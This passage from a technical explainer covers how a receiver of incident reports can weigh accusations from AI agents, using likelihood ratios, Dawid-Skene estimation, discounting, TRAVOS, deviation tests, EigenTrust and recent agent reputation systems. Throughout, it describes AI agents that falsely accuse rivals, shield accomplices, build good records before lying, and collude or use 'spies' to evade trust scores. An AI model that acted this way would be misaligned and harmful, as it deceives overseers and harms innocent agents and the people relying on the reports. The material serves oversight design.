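false accusation rate = innocent peers reported / innocent peers observed

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same kind of ratios to compare AI judges' verdicts with human ones. The likelihood ratio is the catch rate divided by the false accusation rate, which is 20 for Ann and Ben and 5 for Cal. These figures do not depend on the base rate, so the receiver can combine them with the base rate for each case.

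Both rates depend on peers that the reporter did not accuse, and a receiver that checks only reports learns nothing about those peers. The false accusation rate is easier to approximate, because most peers are innocent. The receiver can divide the number of false reports by the number of peers the reporter observed, which gives 2.4% for Ann, 2.9% for Ben and 9.6% for Cal. These estimates are close enough to the true rates to show that Cal is careless. To calculate them, the receiver needs the platform to log which agents each reporter could observe. If the receiver has checked only a random tenth of the reports, it must multiply the number it found to be false by ten.

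The catch rate is harder to measure, especially for a reporter in Ben's position. Even if the receiver checked all 1,000 of his peers, it would find only 20 guilty ones. Applying the beta formula to his 12 catches out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Measuring this rate by staging incidents would probably take less effort than searching for real violations.

Separate rates can also change with what is being judged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated them for AI judges that compared answers from pairs of models, using a random 10% of the cases. The rates varied substantially from one pair to another. A reporter that can recognise a rigged test may be very bad at spotting a data leak, so a receiver with enough verdicts should keep separate rates for different kinds of violation.

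### Estimating error rates without verdicts

When several agents observe the same peers, the receiver can learn about each reporter's error rates even from cases it has not checked. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for doing this with medical records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true answer may be unknown. Applied to incident reports, the method estimates the base rate and each reporter's two rates together by alternating between two steps.

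Suppose three agents observe the same group of peers. The receiver starts by guessing that 10% of the peers are guilty and that each agent reports 60% of guilty peers and 5% of innocent ones. In the first step, it uses these guesses to calculate each peer's probability of guilt, which is 87% for a peer accused by two of the three agents and 19% for a peer accused by only one.

In the second step, the receiver uses these probabilities to revise its guesses. It counts the peer at 87% as 0.87 of a guilty agent and 0.13 of an innocent one, so the agent that stayed silent is counted as missing 0.87 of a violation. An agent that alone accused a peer at 19% is counted as making 0.81 of a false accusation. Adding up these fractions gives new rates for each agent and a new base rate. The receiver then repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. An agent that keeps making accusations nobody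 else supports ends up with a high false accusation rate, even if the receiver never checked any of them.

Ready-made software for this method is available, including a version from the data-labelling company Toloka. The method can also handle missing data, according to the guide to the statistical programming language Stan. An agent's silence should count as a "not guilty" only if the agent could have seen what happened, and otherwise should be treated as missing data.

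The method needs at least three witnesses to the same peers. With two, there are five unknowns (the base rate and two rates for each witness) but only three independent frequencies to estimate them from. The method therefore suits a setting like the simulated fishery, where every agent saw every catch, much better than a hotline that usually receives one report per incident.

The method also relies on agreement between reporters, which can be misleading. Buchegger and Le Boudec point out that the first witness to misbehaviour will disagree with everyone else, so an agent that is unusually good at spotting violations could look like a habitual false accuser. The method further assumes that, given a peer's guilt or innocence, reporters make mistakes independently. Agents that run the same model may well make the same mistakes, and the method would count their agreement as confirmation.

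The reports also fit the model equally well if "guilty" and "innocent" are swapped, which would make the honest agents the liars. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to panels of AI judges, assumes the majority is right. That would be dangerous on a platform where most reporters are abusive. Even a few verdicts can show which labeling is correct, so Dawid and Skene's method is most useful for getting more out of a limited number of checks. The receiver should include the checker as a very reliable but not infallible witness, because Walter and Irwig warn that treating any observer as infallible biases the error rates estimated for the others.

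### Signs that a score is misleading

The simplest test of a set of scores is whether they predict the next verdicts. If the receiver checks 40 new reports from agents that score about 0.75, it should confirm about 30. If it confirms only 20, the scores are too high, perhaps because the prior is too high or the receiver gives old verdicts too much weight. This test can miss a recent change in a single agent, so it also helps to compare the last ten verdicts on each agent's reports with the earlier ones.

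When surroundings affect reporters' scores, the scores move together. If every reporter's score in one department falls in the same month, a drop in misconduct there is a more likely cause than all the reporters becoming careless. The receiver can test this by checking a random sample of the department's agents, whether or not anyone has reported them.

A high score may also come mostly from reports about minor matters. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. Jøsang and Ismail's system can give more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, and a receiver can give more weight to verdicts on serious accusations. If an agent's minor reports nearly always hold up and its serious ones seldom do, its overall score will make the serious ones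 seem more reliable than they are.

An agent's record of accurate reports may not show how accurate it is when it stands to gain from a report. An agent like Ye and Steinhardt's finetuned ones could earn a high score with accurate reports in the fishery, then use that score to get rid of competitors in marketing. The receiver therefore has to keep separate counts for cases in which a false report would have benefited the agent.

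## Weighing one report and combining several

The receiver uses a reporter score by turning it into a weight, which is how far one report should move the receiver's belief about the subject. Suppose two reporters, Dan and Eva, accuse the same agent. Checks have confirmed eight of Dan's ten earlier reports and two of Eva's ten, so the beta formula gives them scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Before they reported, the subject had a 2% chance of being guilty. Four methods for weighing the two accusations give quite different answers, and they differ most over known liars and true reports of surprising incidents.

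### Counting an accusation as part of an observation

Jøsang and Ismail count a second-hand claim as a fraction of something the receiver saw for itself, which they call discounting. Their method splits the receiver's opinion of a reporter with r confirmed and s refuted reports into three shares that add up to 1:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

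For Dan, these are 8/12, 2/12 and 2/12. The accusation splits in the same way. One bad observation and no good ones make 1/3 evidence against the subject and 2/3 uncertainty. The receiver multiplies the 1/3 by its belief in Dan, which leaves 2/9 as evidence against the subject, and treats the remaining 7/9 as uncertainty. To turn these shares back into a number of observations, it divides the evidence by the uncertainty and doubles the result, which gives 0.57. Dan's accusation therefore counts as 0.57 of a violation that the receiver had seen directly, while Eva's counts as 0.12. For a reporter that claims to have seen n violations, the steps reduce to one formula:

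weight = 2rn / ((s + 2)(n + 2) + 2r)

The receiver combines reports by adding their weights, so the two accusations together count as 0.69 of an observation.

The formula also limits what a reporter can gain by exaggerating. However many violations a reporter claims to have seen, the weight of those claims stays below 2r / (s + 2), which is 4 for Dan and 0.4 for Eva. But the limit holds only if the receiver adds up a reporter's claims about a subject before discounting them. Ten violations claimed by Dan count as 2.5 observations if he puts them in one report, but as 5.7 if he files ten reports and the receiver discounts each one separately.

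Jøsang and Ismail designed their rating to forecast how a trader would behave in its next sale, so it does not give the probability that a particular incident happened. If the subject's rating starts at 2% misbehaviour and that starting value counts as two observations, Dan's accusation alone raises it to 24% and Eva's alone raises it to 7%. Even a violation the receiver witnessed itself would raise it only to 35%, because one violation is weak evidence about what the subject will usually do. Discounted weights are therefore better for ranking agents by accumulated suspicion than for deciding whether a report is true.

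### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The odds calculation used earlier for a single report gives the probability that the subject is guilty of this particular offence, and it extends to several reports:

odds after the reports = odds before × ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2 × …

Ann and Cal, the careful and careless reporters in the earlier example, had ratios of 20 and 5. If both accuse an agent that had a 2% chance of being guilty before the reports, the odds of guilt rise from 1:49 to 100:49, a probability of 67%. Ann's report alone would give 29% and Cal's alone 9%. The 67% figure assumes that Ann and Cal make their mistakes independently.

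The receiver can use silence in the same way. Cal reports 60% of guilty peers and 12% of innocent ones, so he stays silent about 40% of guilty peers and 88% of innocent ones. If he could have seen the offence and didn't report it, his silence has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.88, or 0.45. Given both Ann's accusation and Cal's silence, the probability of guilt is 16%.

A receiver that has not measured a reporter's two rates separately can estimate their ratio from the reporter's score if it knows what share of the reporter's earlier peers were guilty. It divides the odds that a report is true by the odds that a peer was guilty. Dan's score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. If 20% of his peers were guilty, the odds of guilt were 1 to 4, so his ratio is 12.

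| Guilty share of earlier peers | Dan's ratio | Chance of guilt after Dan's report | Eva's ratio | Chance of guilt after Eva's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 147 | 75% | 16 | 25% |
| 20% | 12 | 20% | 1.3 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 3 | 6% | 0.33 | 0.7% |

If only 2% of Eva's earlier peers were guilty, being right a quarter of the time is a good record, though it looks poor in every row. In that case, her accusation makes the subject about 12 times as likely to be guilty as before. Discounting gives her a weight of 0.12 in all three cases.

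Ratios based on few observations can be far too high. Suppose a reporter has observed 50 innocent peers and accused none of them. Its measured false accusation rate is zero, so its ratio is infinite, and a single accusation would count as proof. The beta formula instead gives a false accusation rate of 1/52, or 1.9%. With a catch rate of 60%, the ratio is about 31.

### Accusations that point the other way

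A reporter that accuses 30% of guilty agents and 30% of innocent ones has a ratio of 1, so its reports carry no information about guilt. Discounting can still give them weight, because if half of its peers are guilty, checks will confirm about half of its reports. A record of five confirmed reports out of ten gives each accusation a weight of 0.32.

A liar can have a ratio below 1. Suppose an agent protects its accomplices and falsely accuses others, so that it accuses 4% of guilty agents and 40% of innocent ones. Its ratio is 0.1, and an accusation from it lowers the chance that the subject is guilty from 2% to 0.2%. Discounting cannot lower that chance because it treats disbelief in a reporter as uncertainty about the subject. The lowest weight it can give is zero, even to a reporter that has never been right.

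But a receiver that counts a liar's accusations in the subject's favour gives the liar a way to clear its accomplices. Suppose Ann's report has raised an accomplice's chance of guilt to 29%, and the liar then accuses the accomplice too. If the receiver applies the liar's usual ratio of 0.1, the chance falls to 3.9%. This is below the 5% threshold for checking in the first worked example, so under that threshold the receiver would drop a case it should have checked.

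The ratio of 0.1 described how the liar behaved before it had a reason to change. A receiver can remove that reason by treating every accusation with a ratio below 1 as if its ratio were 1. This discards some information from liars that never adapt and from honest agents with a consistent fault, such as reading "pass" as "fail". Repairing those faulty agents is better than reversing their reports.

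### Comparing past claims with what happened

Teacy developed TRAVOS, a method for software agents choosing service providers, in *An Investigation into Trust & Reputation for Agent-Based Virtual Organisations* (2005), and later published it in a journal with Patel and colleagues in *TRAVOS* (2006). A source tells the agent how many good and bad dealings it has had with a provider, and the agent decides how far to believe the source from what happened after it made similar claims.

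Teacy divides the probability of good behaviour, from 0 to 1, into five equal bands. If a source's current claim implies a probability of 0.3, the agent collects the source's earlier claims in the same band, 0.2 to 0.4, and counts how the providers actually behaved. It fits a beta curve to those outcomes and uses the share of the area under the curve between 0.2 and 0.4 as its estimate of the claim's accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the further the agent moves the claim towards complete ignorance. At 100% accuracy the claim stays as it is, at 50% it moves halfway, and at 0% it has no effect.

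In Teacy's worked example, a rival of one provider claims to have had 46 bad dealings with it. Two other sources give the provider good reports based on only a few dealings. Simply adding up the claims puts the provider's reliability at 0.32. But most of the providers that the rival had described in similar terms later behaved well, so the rival's claim has an estimated accuracy below 1%. Adjusting for accuracy raises the reliability estimate to 0.62, and the provider gets the job.

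A receiver can treat an accusation as a claim that the subject's chance of innocence is in the lowest band, below 0.2. With verdicts as the outcomes, Dan's accusation then has an accuracy of 38%, Eva's has almost zero, and one from a reporter with ten confirmed reports out of ten has 91%. The beta formula would put the claim in the wrong band, because one bad observation and no good ones give a one-in-three chance of good behaviour, which is between 0.2 and 0.4. A receiver that used this band would get the absurd result that Dan's accuracy is 50% and the perfect reporter's is 8%, because the perfect reporter's subjects were all guilty, which does not fit a claim that a third of them would be innocent.

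Teacy compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta system that ignored opinions far from the average. Each test had 20 sources and 101 providers, whose reliability ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and Teacy averaged the results over 50 runs. Some sources were accurate, some added random noise, and some lied as much as possible by reporting a reliability of 0.9 as 0.1. Whenever there were liars, TRAVOS did at least as well as the beta system, and its errors shrank as it gained experience with the sources. The beta system did not improve, because it kept no record of which sources had been right. It did slightly better than TRAVOS only when every source was noisy and the agent had fewer than ten past dealings with each.

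When all 20 sources lied, both systems did worse than an agent that gave every provider a reliability of 0.5. TRAVOS can learn to ignore a liar but not to reverse its claims, even though reversing them would have given nearly perfect estimates in this test. Learning to ignore liars also took time. With half the sources lying and ten past dealings with each, agents that combined the sources' claims with their own experience sometimes did worse than agents that used only their own experience. This problem disappeared with 20 past dealings. A receiver with only a few verdicts on each reporter should therefore expect some lies to affect its estimates.

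### Rejecting claims that do not fit

In Buchegger and Le Boudec's method for mobile networks, when a witness reports how often another device misbehaves, the receiving device compares the claimed rate with its own estimate. The witness passes this "deviation test" if the gap is below a fixed threshold. If the witness passes or is already trusted, the receiving device adds a small fraction of the claim to its own counts. Otherwise it ignores the claim. Either way, it records the test result and uses that record to decide whether to trust the witness in future.

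Buchegger and Le Boudec simulated a network of 50 devices. When devices gave accepted claims a weight of 0.1, they identified all the misbehaving devices significantly sooner than when they relied only on their own observations. The simulations included networks in which 10%, 50% and 90% of devices lied, and Buchegger and Le Boudec report few false identifications. A liar can pass the test by exaggerating only slightly, but then it hardly changes the receiver's estimate. It can also earn trust by telling the truth for a while, or by repeating what other devices have said, before it starts to lie. The system limits the damage by letting old trust fade.

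The method works badly for a true report of a surprising incident. The receiver estimates the subject's rate of misbehaviour at 2%, but the beta formula gives a rate of 67% from one claimed violation. The report would fail any threshold below the difference of 65 percentage points. If the receiver trusts only reporters with scores above 0.7, it will accept Dan's accusation and ignore Eva's, even if Eva has seen a serious offence.

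The deviation test would also ignore untrusted reporters who agree with each other, however many there were. Three independent reports with ratios of 5 raise a 2% chance of guilt to 72%, but each one fails the deviation test separately, so the receiver's estimate stays at 2%. The low starting probability already makes the receiver sceptical of surprising accusations, and the deviation test counts the surprise against them a second time.

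Failed tests also lower the trust rating of an accurate first witness. A new reporter that starts at 0.5 and files three true but surprising reports would drop to 0.2. For this reason, Buchegger and Le Boudec chose to reduce the influence of untrusted witnesses without punishing them. In their network, ignoring the first witness does limited harm, because others will soon see a device that keeps misbehaving. But an AI agent may leak a file only once, in front of a single witness.

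The deviation test is more useful for deciding what to do with a report than for deciding whether it is true. A receiver can have surprising claims from untrusted reporters checked instead of discarding them, and change a reporter's score only after a verdict.

### Two applications to language-model agents

Two systems from 2026 apply these ideas to agents built on language models. Both rate how well agents perform their tasks, and neither has been tested on accusations of misconduct.

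*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of agents that answer the same question and combine their answers by a weighted vote. If the weights depend only on past performance, a few agents can build up good records and then outvote an honest majority. MiniRep therefore combines each agent's record with an assessment of its current answer. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and a second model checks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees. MiniRep also measures how closely the answers agree and limits the combined influence of agents that run the same model. It then selects seven of the ten agents and weights their votes.

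Three of the ten agents were malicious. On 100 difficult mathematics problems, MiniRep averaged 61.95% correct across 112 combinations of agents and attacks. The best alternative, a beta reputation system, got 54.37%. On programming tasks, MiniRep led by only 0.23 percentage points under attack, and without an attack it trailed a simple majority vote by 1.75 points. In eight programming tests where the attackers first built up good records, it beat the best alternative five times and tied twice.

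These results suggest that a receiver should examine the evidence attached to a report even when the reporter has an excellent record. They don't show how much the reputation scores contributed, because the alternatives did not assess the current answer before voting.

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Buchegger and Le Boudec's system for agents that pass work to one another. Its scheme, RAPS, keeps the separate ratings for conduct and for trust as a witness but changes the deviation test. The new test divides the gap between the two estimates by their combined standard deviation, which allows larger gaps when both estimates rest on little evidence.

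This makes the test fairer to witnesses when the receiver knows little about the subject. One bad observation of an unknown agent differs from the receiver's estimate by only 0.45 standard deviations. If the receiver has 48 good observations of the subject and no bad ones, the difference is 2.7 standard deviations, and it grows to 11.3 if the witness has seen ten violations instead of one. An untrusted witness with strong evidence of surprising misconduct is therefore more likely to fail the test than one with weak evidence.

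Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 multiple-choice questions with five agents, three of them instructed to lie. It got 83.0% right, and 33.3% without its reputation ratings. The lying agents gave wrong answers to the questions but no false testimony about their peers, and the published algorithm omits the step that consults witnesses. The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn to avoid peers whose bad work they have seen, but it provides little evidence about whether the modified deviation test stops false accusations.

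### Choosing a method and testing the weights

The four methods measure the strength of an accusation in different units, so their results for Dan and Eva are not directly comparable. The table assumes that 20% of the two reporters' earlier peers were guilty. It also includes a third reporter, a liar whose reports have never been right.

| Method | Dan's accusation | Eva's accusation | The liar's accusation |
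|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.57 of an observation | 0.12 of an observation | No effect |
| Likelihood ratios | Raises the chance of guilt from 2% to 20% | Raises it to 2.6% | Lowers it, unless the receiver sets a minimum ratio of 1 |
| TRAVOS, lowest band | Keeps 38% of its strength | Has almost no effect | Has almost no effect |
| Deviation test, trusting scores above 0.7 | Accepted with a small weight | Ignored | Ignored |

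Likelihood ratios are best for deciding what to do about a particular incident, because they give a probability that the receiver can use to weigh the consequences of ignoring the report, checking it or acting on it. They require estimates of the base rate and each reporter's error rates. A receiver that has only counts of confirmed and refuted reports can use discounting to rank subjects until it has better data. TRAVOS is more useful when reporters give graded claims, such as a 30% or 90% chance of guilt, because the receiver can learn how often the subject is guilty when a given reporter says 90%.

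The receiver can test the probabilities it gets from likelihood ratios against new verdicts, just as it tests reporter scores. If the probabilities are too high, it should look separately at cases with one report and cases with several. If they are too high even for single reports, the ratios or the base rate is wrong. If they are accurate for single reports but too high for combined ones, the reporters are probably making the same mistakes, and the receiver is counting one piece of evidence several times.

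## Judging a reporter who has no record: EigenTrust

A receiver can score a reporter only after checking some of its reports, and most agents will never have one checked. The 1,000 agents on the invented platform filed 41 reports. Even if each came from a different agent and the receiver checked them all, 959 agents would still have no record as reporters. The beta formula gives all of them the same starting score, so it doesn't help the receiver judge a first report from any of them.

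Other agents may know more about the reporter than the receiver does, because they hand each other tasks, use the results and notice when the work is bad. A receiver that already trusts a few agents could find out whom they trust, then whom those agents trust, and so on until it reaches the reporter. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) turned this idea into a calculation for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered almost any request with a decoy file that was corrupted or did not work.

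### From ratings to shares of trust

Each agent first rates the agents it has dealt with:

s(i, j) = agent i's satisfactory dealings with j − its unsatisfactory dealings with j

Suppose agent B has had 19 good dealings and one bad one with A, two good ones with M1, and five bad ones with C. Its ratings are 18, 2 and −5. EigenTrust sets the negative rating to zero and divides the others by their total:

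c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / (sum of i's positive ratings)

B now gives 0.9 of its trust to A, 0.1 to M1 and none to C. Because every agent's shares add up to 1, a dishonest agent gains nothing by giving its friends enormous ratings. An agent that has given no positive ratings gives all its trust to the pre-trusted agents, the ones the receiver trusts from the start.

The receiver begins with all the trust in the hands of the pre-trusted agents. At each step, every agent passes on what it holds according to its shares, except for a fraction a, which goes straight back to the pre-trusted agents:

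new t(j) = (1 − a) × [sum over all i of c(i, j) × t(i)] + a × p(j)

Here t(j) is agent j's current score. With five pre-trusted agents, p(j) is 1/5 for each of them and 0 for everyone else. The receiver repeats the step until the scores stop changing, which took fewer than ten steps in a simulated network of 1,000 peers. Values that such a multiplication leaves unchanged form an eigenvector, which gives the method its name.

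An agent's score is also the share of time a visitor would spend at that agent while moving from one agent to another. At each step, the visitor jumps back to a pre-trusted agent with probability a, and otherwise chooses the next agent according to the current agent's ratings.

### A colluding pair

This example has four agents, A, B, M1 and M2. A is pre-trusted and trusts only B. B gives 0.9 of its trust to A and 0.1 to M1, as above but without C. M1 and M2 collude, and each trusts only the other.

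If a is zero, the pair ends up with all the trust, because trust that reaches M1 goes to M2, then back to M1, and never leaves the pair. Every two steps, the pair gains a tenth of the trust A and B still hold, so after 100 steps it has more than 99%.

With a = 0.2, a fifth of the pair's trust goes back to A at every step:

| | A | B | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
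| Step 2 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Final scores | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The pair finishes with 15% of the trust. That total depends only on how much trust enters from outside:

pair's total = (1 − a) / a × 0.1 × B's score = 4 × 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.15

M1 and M2 cannot raise it by praising each other more, because they already give each other all their trust. They need more trust from B, or from someone else whom A's trust reaches.

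A larger a reduces the pair's total, from 30% at 0.1 to 3% at 0.5. But it also makes the scores depend more on the receiver's initial choice and less on what the agents have learned about each other.

The calculation cannot distinguish colluders from isolated honest agents. If B withdrew its 0.1 from M1, the pair's score would drop to zero. Two honest agents that had dealt only with each other would also score zero, however good their work was.

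### The file-sharing simulations

Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks of roughly 60 to 200 peers, with three pre-trusted peers in each of the attack tests. Good peers passed on a bad file by accident in 5% of cases, so no reputation system could have eliminated bad downloads. They simulated four strategies for malicious peers and discussed two more without simulating them.

| Strategy of the malicious peers | Result with EigenTrust |
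|---|---|
| Each uploads only bad files and has no partners at the start | About 10% of downloads are bad, even when up to 70% of peers are malicious |
| They also form a ring and vouch for each other | About 10% are bad when 40% of peers are malicious, compared with 87% without EigenTrust |
| Ring members upload some good files as camouflage | At worst 28% are bad, when half of the ring's uploads are good |
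| Some peers upload only good files and vouch for others that upload only bad ones | Attackers get about 5,000 bad downloads for 400 to 500 good uploads |
| A peer takes a new identity after each bad upload | Not simulated; EigenTrust alone does not stop it |
| A peer sends one virus in every 100 uploads | Not simulated; EigenTrust does not address it |

The well-behaved accomplices, which Kamvar and colleagues call "malicious spies", are the most worrying for a receiver of incident reports. Camouflage takes an attacker a lot of effort because peers that upload bad files eventually lose the trust of those that download them. A spy never uploads a bad file, so no one has a reason to rate it down. With 500 good uploads, attackers using spies got other peers to download about twice as many bad files as attackers using camouflage did. EigenTrust still did better than no reputation system in every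 mix of spies and uploaders tested.

Suppose that B, in the four-agent example, is a spy that does excellent work for A but gives all of its own trust to M1. B's work is good, so A still gives all of its trust to B. With a = 0.2, the colluding pair now ends with 64% of the trust instead of 15%.

The virus case resembles a reporter that builds up a good score on minor matters and then tells one damaging lie.

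These are good results for choosing suppliers, but accusations are harder to judge. In the simulation, a peer that downloaded a bad file recognised it, rated the supplier and tried another one. But a receiver that wrongly suspends an agent may never find out that the report was false, so it may not give the reporter the bad rating that would correct its score.

The simulations also assumed that nobody tampered with the scores. A real file-sharing network had no central authority to calculate them, so Kamvar and colleagues had several peers calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote. A coordinated group with more than 40% of the peers could have influenced those votes. A receiver that collects the ratings and calculates the scores itself avoids this problem, but dishonest ratings can still distort the results.

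### Accusations that leave no trace

An accusation is a negative rating, and EigenTrust sets negative ratings to zero. Suppose A, the most trusted of the four original agents, reports that M1 leaked a customer database. A has never dealt with M1, so A's rating of M1 falls from 0 to −1. EigenTrust resets it to 0, so no score changes.

If B makes the same accusation, its rating of M1 falls from 2 to 1, and the colluding pair's share of the trust falls from 15% to 9%. A second accusation from B would leave the pair with no trust, and a third would have no effect. However serious the offence, an accusation can only take back trust the accuser had already given the subject. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem when they noted that the adjusted ratings do not distinguish a peer with a bad record from a stranger.

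The same step also protects agents from slander. If a thousand agents that had never rated A positively made false accusations against it, A's score would not change. This is a sensible tradeoff for a system that only has to find good suppliers, since a user can avoid both strangers and known cheats and still get the file. But a receiver of incident reports has to tell strangers from known cheats.

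Keeping negative ratings in the calculation is also difficult. Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, ask what A should think of C if A distrusts B and B distrusts C. A might trust C, if B's values are so different from A's that B's enemies are likely to be A's friends. Or A might distrust C, if B has poor judgement and C's is even worse. Under the first reading, a chain of opinions that loops back to its start can lead a user to distrust himself. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2010), in *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust*, also describe logical consistency as a difficulty in modelling how distrust spreads.

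Guha and colleagues tested several rules on 841,372 ratings from Epinions, a consumer review site whose users could mark each other as trusted or distrusted. They hid one rating at a time and predicted it from the rest. On a test set with equal numbers of trusted and distrusted users, guessing would be wrong half the time. The version closest to EigenTrust, which passed trust directly from one user to the next, was wrong 17.5% of the time when it spread only trust. The error fell to 16.2% when trust spread along the whole chain and distrust counted only at the last step, but rose to 20.6% when distrust also spread along the chain. The best combination of methods counted distrust only at the last step and was wrong 14.7% of the time.

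The experiment measured how well each rule predicted users' opinions, and those opinions may have been unfair. Still, the one-step rule is a reasonable model for incident reports. The receiver can use chains of trust to decide how much attention A deserves, then apply A's accusation to M1 alone. It should not automatically suspect every agent that M1 has distrusted or praised.

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) scores AI agents and keeps accusations in the calculation. When one agent flags another for spam or harmful behaviour, the accused agent's score falls by an amount that depends on the flag's severity and the reporter's reputation. TrustFlow also scores each agent separately by subject area, so an agent that earns trust by doing medical work gains standing mainly in medicine. Separate scores would be useful for judging reporters too, since an agent that others trust on accounting may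 know very little about security breaches.

In a test with 50 agents, flagging two malicious ones cut their reputations by 60% to 66% and left the ranks of legitimate agents unchanged. Both flags were accurate, so the test provides no evidence about the effect of false flags. Seliuchenko also reports that four kinds of attack lowered search precision by at most four percentage points. But precision here counts a search result as correct if the agent works in the right subject area, whether or not it is honest. When five finance agents formed a ring to boost each other, precision rose by two points, which does not show that the ring failed.

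### Good service and good judgement

EigenTrust assumes that a peer that provides good files will also rate other peers honestly, so it judges witnesses by their conduct. Ozer and colleagues' experiment gives this approach some support, but spies exploit it.

Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* that EigenTrust performs poorly against spies. To make spying harder, they proposed running it a second time with every positive rating reversed, so that trust flows from an agent to those that rated it well. The spies and their partners had given good ratings only to each other, so no trust from the pre-trusted agents could reach them. A receiver could then be suspicious of agents that score well in the normal calculation and zero in the reversed one. Attackers can easily get around this by also giving good ratings to a few honest peers,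 a tactic that Donato and colleagues included among their new attack models.

Another remedy is to hold agents responsible for those they recommend. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) describes RepuLink, a system in which agents explicitly endorse each other. When an agent receives bad ratings, the agents that endorsed it lose reputation, those that endorsed the endorsers lose less, and so on. Good ratings raise endorsers' reputations in the same way. A newcomer starts with a score based on its endorsers' reputations.

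In a small demonstration, three agents behaved equally well, each earning positive ratings 60% of the time. The one that had endorsed a good agent rose to about 0.87 on the paper's scale, the one that had endorsed a bad agent fell to about 0.60, and the one that had endorsed nobody finished between them. Under this rule, vouching for M1 would lower B's score even if B's own work was flawless.

The larger tests are less informative. Wu and Konstantinidis used ratings from two Bitcoin trading sites and measured how often each system ranked a user with a high reputation above one with a low reputation. RepuLink got 81% and 85% of these pairs right, compared with 68% and 76% for EigenTrust. But the trading sites had no endorsements, so the researchers added some from Epinions. They also defined a high reputation partly by how many endorsements a user had received, and a spy's partners could easily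 collect endorsements. The tests did not include an attack by spies.

A receiver can avoid the assumption about good service by having agents rate each other's reports instead of their work. A could count how many of B's reports it had confirmed itself and how many it had found to be false. Agents whose reports were confirmed would then gain more trust. The method would still assume that a good witness to incidents is a good judge of other witnesses, but this is a smaller leap than assuming the same of an agent that does good work. It needs agents that can see the same events, as in Ye and Steinhardt's fishery. Where agents rarely see what others have reported, there would be too few ratings for trust to spread.

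### Who chooses the pre-trusted agents

In the four-agent example, A was the only pre-trusted agent, and the colluding pair got 15% of the trust. If the receiver had mistakenly pre-trusted M1 as well, the pair would have got 58%. Pre-trusting one wrong agent does far more damage than B's small misjudgement of M1.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing a very small number of pre-trusted peers, such as the designers of the network, and stress that none can belong to a malicious group. They leave how to choose them to future research. Pre-trusted peers can stay anonymous, which helps protect them. They rarely had the highest scores in the simulations, so an attacker could not identify them from the top of the ranking.

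Even when the pre-trusted agents are chosen honestly, EigenTrust rewards them and penalises the rest, which Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) call a major drawback. Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues (2012), in *Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack*, showed that the method is also vulnerable when a network is divided into communities. For example, if a company picked all its pre-trusted agents from the engineering department, agents in the sales department might receive almost no trust, simply because the two departments seldom worked together. Reports from sales would then look unreliable whatever their quality.

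Any method has to start by trusting something, and the receiver of an incident report already trusts whoever checks its reports. It can rely on those checks to choose pre-trusted agents. For a while, it can have every report from a few candidates checked, then keep the candidates with the best records. A good record is better evidence of reliability than having joined early or belonging to the platform's owner. The candidates should come from every part of the platform.

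The receiver can also recalculate the scores, leaving out one pre-trusted agent at a time. In the example with A and M1, leaving out M1 would cut the pair's share from 58% to 15%. When a group's trust depends this heavily on one sponsor, the receiver should check the sponsor's record and the group's reports before relying on either. A small, isolated department could show the same pattern for innocent reasons.

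### Combining a record with other agents' trust

*Deliberative Curation* is a protocol for groups of AI agents that decide together which contributions to accept into a shared knowledge base. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, combines each agent's own beta score with its EigenTrust score to set the weight of its vote:

weight = γ × beta score + (1 − γ) × EigenTrust score

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. A minimum weight gives every agent some influence, and a maximum prevents any one agent from dominating.

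The two scores are on different scales, so a receiver that borrows this formula should rescale one of them. Beta scores run from 0 to 1, but EigenTrust scores add up to 1 across all agents, so the average among 100 agents is 0.01. With γ at 0.5, having ten times the average trust would add only 0.045 to an agent's weight compared with having average trust. Raising its beta score from 0.5 to 0.75 would add 0.125. Dividing every EigenTrust score by the highest one would make the two scores comparable.

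Johnson simulated 100 scripted agents that voted on 1,000 contributions, and ran each configuration 30 times. Some agents were honest, while others approved everything, copied the most reputable voter, or built up trust to abuse it later. The main measure was precision, the share of accepted contributions that were good.

| | 40% of agents honest | 25% of agents honest |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
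| Without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Reputation weights helped more when fewer agents were honest, but keeping votes secret until everyone had voted helped even more. A receiver that asks several agents about the same incident can easily do the same by collecting each agent's account before showing that agent the others' accounts.

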